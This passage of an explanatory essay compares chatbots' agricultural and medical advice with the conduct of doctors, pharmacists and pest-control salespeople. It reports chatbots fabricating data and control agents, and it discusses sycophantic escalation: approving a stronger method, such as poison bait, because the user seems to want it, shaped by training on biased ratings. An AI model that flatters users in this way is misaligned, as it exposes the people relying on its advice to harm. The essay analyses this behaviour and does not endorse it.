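ChatGPT made a more striking error in an informal test described in the UC Rice Blog's *Be Wary of Relying on Chat GPT for Agricultural Questions*. Asked which insecticides growers could use against armyworms in water-seeded rice, it named six, only one of which was in use in California's rice fields. The others were not for armyworms, not used in California or no longer on sale. A grower who read the labels would probably have caught most of these mistakes before spraying. The post is undated and doesn't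 give the model's version, so we can't tell from it how a current chatbot would do. The same applies to an old test at Washington State University, in which ChatGPT gave the wrong waiting time between spraying a herbicide and sowing grass for seed.

Tzachor and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4 gave ambiguous advice about pesticides for the fall armyworm, a caterpillar that attacks maize. According to *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), ChatGPT's advice for Nigerian cassava growers included herbicide timing that would have damaged the crop. The farmer in Chuzhou lost his sesame because the herbicide itself was unsuited to the crop.

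Other specialists have been much more favourable. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), agronomists rated several models' answers to open-ended questions very highly, with no statistically significant differences between the models. The contrast with GROW is probably due in part to GROW's harder questions, which included multi-step problems and details from long labels. An AI judge gave marks similar to the agronomists', sometimes slightly lower, but its marks for individual answers had only a low to medium correlation with theirs. Many studies of chatbot advice rely on an AI judge, so their results should be treated with caution, especially when the models they compare perform similarly.

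The same test can also produce a very different result a few months later. The Extension Foundation describes an experiment in which researchers asked three OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether a given area of pasture was enough for a cow and calf in two American counties. Accuracy ranged from 0.2% to 99.8%, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave roughly opposite answers. A model that is wrong 99.8% of the time is consistent, although the foundation's headline stresses how much ChatGPT's answers vary. A farmer who asked it again to check would almost certainly get the same wrong answer.

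### Non-chemical options, real and invented

Chatbots can list many alternatives to pesticides. Wyckhuys (2025), in *General-purpose AI models can generate actionable knowledge on agroecological crop protection*, asked DeepSeek and the free version of ChatGPT about non-chemical control of nine major insects, weeds and plant diseases. For the silverleaf whitefly, DeepSeek listed an average of about 14 options for each type of control, such as predators or plant extracts, and ChatGPT listed about 6. Both were broadly right about which approaches work better.

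A model that can list dozens of non-chemical measures for a crop pest can probably list more than two for rats in a shed, so running out of mild options may not be why chatbots recommend poison. They may turn to poison after one method fails because the user's question or the earlier conversation makes it a likely continuation. Wyckhuys's detailed instructions asked explicitly for non-chemical methods, so the study shows what the models could retrieve but not what they would suggest to someone who just wants the pest gone.

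ChatGPT and DeepSeek both made up control agents or references, confused scientific names and left out important methods. Their estimates of how effective individual methods are in the field were almost unrelated. Wyckhuys assessed accuracy largely by comparing the two models with each other, which can show that at least one is wrong but not which one.

*Human versus machine*, by Wyckhuys, Akutse and colleagues, used a better standard of comparison, a nearly exhaustive human review of the fall armyworm's natural enemies. It compared this review with answers from ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek and ScholarAI, an add-on that connects ChatGPT to academic databases. The AI figures for how common various insect diseases are ranged from 84.5% below the published values to 2,400% above them. An error of 2,400% would turn a true figure of 2% into 50%. All three tools also fabricated data, though they got the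 broad patterns right.

Exaggerating how well a mild measure works can lead people to use a harsher one, even though the mistake may seem safe. A grower who expects a predatory insect to remove half the caterpillars, and sees it remove hardly any, will seem to have good reason to switch to a spray. With accurate figures, the grower could combine several weak measures from the start.

### Medical answers and the cost of caution

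Doctors rate chatbots' medical answers more highly, but these ratings are weak evidence of how chatbots compare with doctors. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes a competition in which 34 students and staff submitted 212 health questions with the answers they got from ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro or a small Llama 3 model. Nine physicians judged 76.2% of the answers accurate. Answers about pregnancy and about ear, nose and throat problems were rated best, while those about internal medicine, neurology and skin problems were rated worst and had higher scores for potential harm.

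The researchers estimated that the four chatbots, all now old models, made errors at roughly double the rate of human physicians. But the physicians in the study only graded answers, so the two rates come from different questions. The chatbots' rate may be too high, because one of the prizes went to the entry with the answer most likely to cause harm, which gave some participants a reason to look for bad answers. It could also be too low, because very specific questions got more accurate answers and a worried patient may write a vaguer one.

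Training the models further on medical textbooks, guidelines and research articles didn't help. A panel of seven doctors and trainees preferred the original versions of Gemini and Llama, and had no clear preference between the two versions of ChatGPT. Specialist sources have had mixed results in farming too. ExtensionBot scored highest on labels in GROW's test but came third overall. In AgriBench, a blind comparison of 27 chatbots, it came sixth, behind four general-purpose chatbots and one agricultural competitor.

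An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether wrong advice was too cautious or not cautious enough. Bean and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake equally when they measured how often models alone chose the right course of action. Telling a woman with a harmless headache to go to hospital would count the same as telling a woman with a stroke to rest, though only the second would be rated dangerous on a severity scale for advice.

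Excessive caution also does harm. Suppose 1,000 people describe a symptom and 20 of them need urgent care. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital catches all 20, but the other 980 lose a day and may undergo unnecessary tests. Users would soon learn to ignore it. In the DailySafe tests on everyday plans, GPT-6 Sol backed dangerous plans about as often as it failed to back safe ones. Those tests did not include human professionals for comparison, and a good dietitian also makes both kinds of mistake. For example, a plan that is too lax about gluten leaves someone with coeliac disease ill, while one that is too strict could cause a relapse in someone recovering from an eating disorder.

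### What doctors do when a patient asks for a drug

Doctors also give in to patients' requests. In *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 doctors in three American cities. In half of the roles, the actors played patients with symptoms of major depression. In the other half, they played patients with an adjustment disorder, a milder state of distress after a difficult event, for which the case for a drug is much weaker. The researchers randomly assigned the actors to ask for a specific brand of antidepressant, for medicine in general, or for nothing.

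| What the actor asked for | Prescribed an antidepressant, major depression | Prescribed an antidepressant, adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |
| Medicine in general | 76% | 39% |
| A particular brand | 53% | 55% |

When actors posing as patients with adjustment disorder asked for a drug by brand name, prescribing rose by 45 percentage points. The researchers assigned the requests at random, so the requests almost certainly caused most of the rise. The doctors had agreed to take part in a study but became suspicious of only 13% of the actors, so few can have changed their behavior because they thought they were being observed.

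Agreeing to requests was often good for the patients with major depression. The researchers defined minimally acceptable care as an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health professional or a follow-up within two weeks. Doctors provided it to 56% of these patients who asked for nothing, 90% of those who asked for a brand by name and 98% of those who asked for medicine in general. A rule against responding to requests would have left more of them untreated. For the same reason, a chatbot could be right to become more willing to recommend treatment after a request.

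The request also affected the diagnosis. NIMH's *Actor-Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression* reports that doctors were more likely to consider and record depression when the actor asked for medicine (88% compared with 65%), and to record an adjustment disorder (50% compared with 18%). The request may have led some doctors to look more carefully and others to record a diagnosis that justified the prescription. A user's wording can affect a chatbot in either of these ways.

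NEJM Clinician describes a later analysis, apparently from the same trial, of 199 visits in which actors posing as patients asked for an antidepressant. Doctors refused in 36% of visits for depression and 53% of visits for adjustment disorder, so even when patients asked for the drug, doctors were more likely to refuse it if it was less appropriate. The actors all played insured, middle-aged white women, and the visits took place in 2003 and 2004, so the rates may differ for other patients or today's doctors.

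An experiment with an opioid painkiller suggests that doctors resist more when the drug is more dangerous. McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Patient Medication Requests on Physician Prescribing Behavior*, showed 192 doctors videos of patients and asked what they would prescribe. U.S. Pharmacist reports that about 20% would have given oxycodone to a patient with sciatica who asked for it by name, compared with 1% when the patient made no specific request. Most doctors would therefore not have prescribed it even when asked. Doctors may behave differently with a real patient in pain than with one on a screen.

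None of this allows a fair comparison with chatbots. A doctor who prescribes an antidepressant can examine the patient and arrange to see them again, which makes the decision less risky than a chatbot's approval of the same drug. Jamil and Schmitt's test concerned seriously ill people planning to treat themselves, so its results can't be fairly compared with Kravitz and colleagues' 55%, which involved requests of very different severity.

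Ratings can encourage doctors to agree with patients, much as they can train a model to agree with users. ECRI's *When Doctors and Patients Disagree, Doctors’ Ratings May Suffer* (2018) summarises a study of more than 1,300 visits to family doctors. Patients made a specific request in 68% of the visits, and doctors granted 85% of the requests. Many of those requests were presumably sensible, so the 85% doesn't show how often doctors agreed against their better judgement. But refusing could lower a patient's satisfaction. A developer that trains a model on biased ratings affects more people than a doctor who gives in to bad ratings, because the training changes the advice for everyone who uses the model, not just one doctor's patients.

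### Antibiotics that patients may not even want

*The effect of a GP's perception of a patient request for antibiotics* (Domen, Aabenhus and colleagues, 2025) found the same pressure on a larger scale, in antibiotic prescribing for coughs and sore throats. It analysed 4,982 consultations from early 2020 in 18 European countries. Family doctors recorded whether they thought the patient, or a child's parent, had asked for antibiotics. After adjustment for factors such as age, fever and severity of illness, the odds of a prescription were 4.35 times as high when the doctor perceived a request.

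An odds ratio of 4.35 means that the probability of a prescription rose by a smaller factor. If a patient has a 25% chance of getting antibiotics, the odds are 1 to 3. Multiplying them by 4.35 gives 1.45 to 1, which is a 59% chance, or a little more than twice as high. The effect was larger for flu-like illness, with an odds ratio of almost 14, although antibiotics do nothing against influenza. That estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 35.

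The survey can't prove that requests caused the prescriptions. Doctors reported both, and a doctor who had already decided to prescribe may have been more likely to remember a request. Sicker patients may also ask more often, and doctors prescribed antibiotics to 59% of patients they considered severely ill, compared with 15% of those they considered mildly ill.

Researchers found that private health providers in India give inappropriate antibiotics because of what they imagine patients want. *Provider misperceptions, not knowledge or profit, drive inappropriate antibiotic prescribing in India* (LoJacono and Hopper, 2025) describes a study of 2,282 providers, including pharmacies and people with little formal training. The researchers sent people posing as patients to seek help for childhood diarrhoea without signs of a bacterial infection. Antibiotics are wrong for most such cases, but 70%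 of providers gave them, as did 62% of those who knew they were inappropriate.

When people posing as patients said they would prefer oral rehydration salts, the standard treatment, inappropriate antibiotic use fell by 17 percentage points. Removing the profit from selling antibiotics made no meaningful difference. In a separate experiment, 1,189 caregivers didn't favour providers who gave antibiotics. If a caregiver asks only for help and the provider offers an unnecessary antibiotic, the advice goes further than the request, so the lead is positive. Yao's framework attributes a similar error to chatbots, which may act on a guess about what the user really wants, but the Indian study supports its claim with experimental evidence.

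Doctors may not notice how much they give in to patients. *Between Patient Pressure and Professional Responsibility* surveyed 180 doctors, and 87.2% said they don't yield to pressure for unnecessary antibiotics. Four in five said patients typically expect them. These doctors may be unusually firm, but prescription records and visits from actors posing as patients are better evidence of that than doctors' own reports.

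### Sales pay in pest control

A pest-control adviser may also earn money from a stronger recommendation. The NPMA, the American pest-control trade association, surveyed companies and found that they most often pay salespeople base pay plus commission. The commission is most often paid on any closed sale. If the customer cancels early, some companies take it back and others impose no penalty. The University of Florida's advisory service, UF/IFAS, warns that some salespeople have told customers they need treatments they didn't need. Florida's pest-control laws prohibit this, but a householder who can't tell whether termites are present may never find out that the treatment was unnecessary.

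Farm studies disagree about whether sales interests increase pesticide use. Wuepper, Roleff and Finger surveyed 733 Swiss fruit growers who faced an invasive fruit fly. TABLE reports that growers with public advisers were 9–10% more likely to use preventive measures such as nets, while those with private advisers were 8–9% more likely to use synthetic insecticides. Lichtenberg and Berlind (2005) found in *Does It Matter who Scouts?* that Maryland soybean growers had a lower demand for pesticides than others if scouts with public training checked their fields. But growers choose their advisers, and those who already prefer chemicals may choose a chemical dealer. The Swiss team tested for such hidden differences and considered them an unlikely explanation, but only random assignment could rule them out.

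The strongest evidence on the other side comes from California, where farmers hire licensed pest control advisers, partly because identifying pests and estimating their numbers takes special skill (Rosenheim and Culshaw Maurer, 2025, Journal of Pest Science). Some of these advisers earn sales commissions. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Drivers of Agricultural Pesticide Use in California* reports that farmers whose advisers earned commissions didn't use more pesticide overall, or more against insects, diseases or weeds, but did use 8.4% more adjuvants, additives that help a spray work. Differences in pesticide use seemed to depend more on how much risk farmers were willing to take with their crops.

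Rosenheim and Culshaw Maurer (2025), writing in a magazine for pest-control advisers, suggest why commissions had so little effect. Commissions are based on the profit from a sale, not its price, and profits on pesticides are small. The adviser's relationship with the client also matters. These explanations come from advisers and retailers, who have a stake in the answer. They may not apply to a door-to-door salesperson, who earns a commission on a single contract and may never see the customer again.

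A chatbot usually earns no commission on rat poison, which is a real advantage over a salesperson who does. Its developer still benefits if users like its answers enough to return. If a householder has rats in a shed, an overly agreeable chatbot might recommend poison bait too early because the householder seems to want it. A salesperson could do so even if the householder preferred traps.

### Accuracy on one question and risk over many

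Neither GROW's 60% nor the physicians' 76.2% measures escalation, because the specialists marked each answer separately. Suppose one chatbot gives a slightly wrong answer to every question about rats but recommends traps throughout, while another answers every first question perfectly and then approves whatever stronger method the user proposes. The second would score higher on first answers but be more dangerous to follow. Inaccuracy can also contribute to escalation, since a chatbot without accurate information about the limits on a product's label has less basis for objecting when the user wants to exceed them.

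The research on doctors has a similar limitation. Kravitz and colleagues' actors saw each doctor only once, so the study didn't test whether the doctor would have agreed to more at later visits. A follow-up could lead to a higher dose or let the doctor correct the original mistake. These studies establish that requests also influence trained professionals, which weakens any claim that the problem is unique to AI, but they can't show whether doctors or chatbots escalate more.

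Without a chatbot, many people might search the web, ask on a forum or do nothing rather than consult a professional. According to a report on Tzachor and colleagues' study, about 570 million small and medium-sized farms need training, but bad roads, language barriers and a shortage of staff keep advisers away from many of them. Wyckhuys cites a study of an AI adviser in Kenya that raised farmers' yields by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 for about $1.50 a season. The same service promotes seeds coated with insecticide and overhead spraying with neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, which Wyckhuys considers a marked departure from best practice. A farmer with no other adviser could reasonably accept worse pest-control advice in return for higher yields, though the insecticides may harm neighbours and pollinating insects.

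Web searches can now return AI answers too. In *Beware of Google/AI Answers*, Prostko (2025), a weed scientist at the University of Georgia, describes a call from an established crop consultant who asked how much of the herbicide Sonalan to use in field corn. Prostko had worked with the crop since 1987 and knew of no label that allowed this use. The consultant had found the idea on Google. Professionals can evidently be misled as well, but this one called a specialist before recommending anything.

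Whether a chatbot makes advice safer depends on where people would otherwise have gone for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of people who ask a professional get dangerous advice, compared with 5% of those who ask a chatbot and 8% of those who ask a forum. If 30 of 100 chatbot users would otherwise have seen a professional and 70 would have asked the forum, their average risk without the chatbot would be 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 8% = 6.2%. With the chatbot, the average falls to 5%, but the risk for the 30 who would have seen a professional rises from 2% to 5%.
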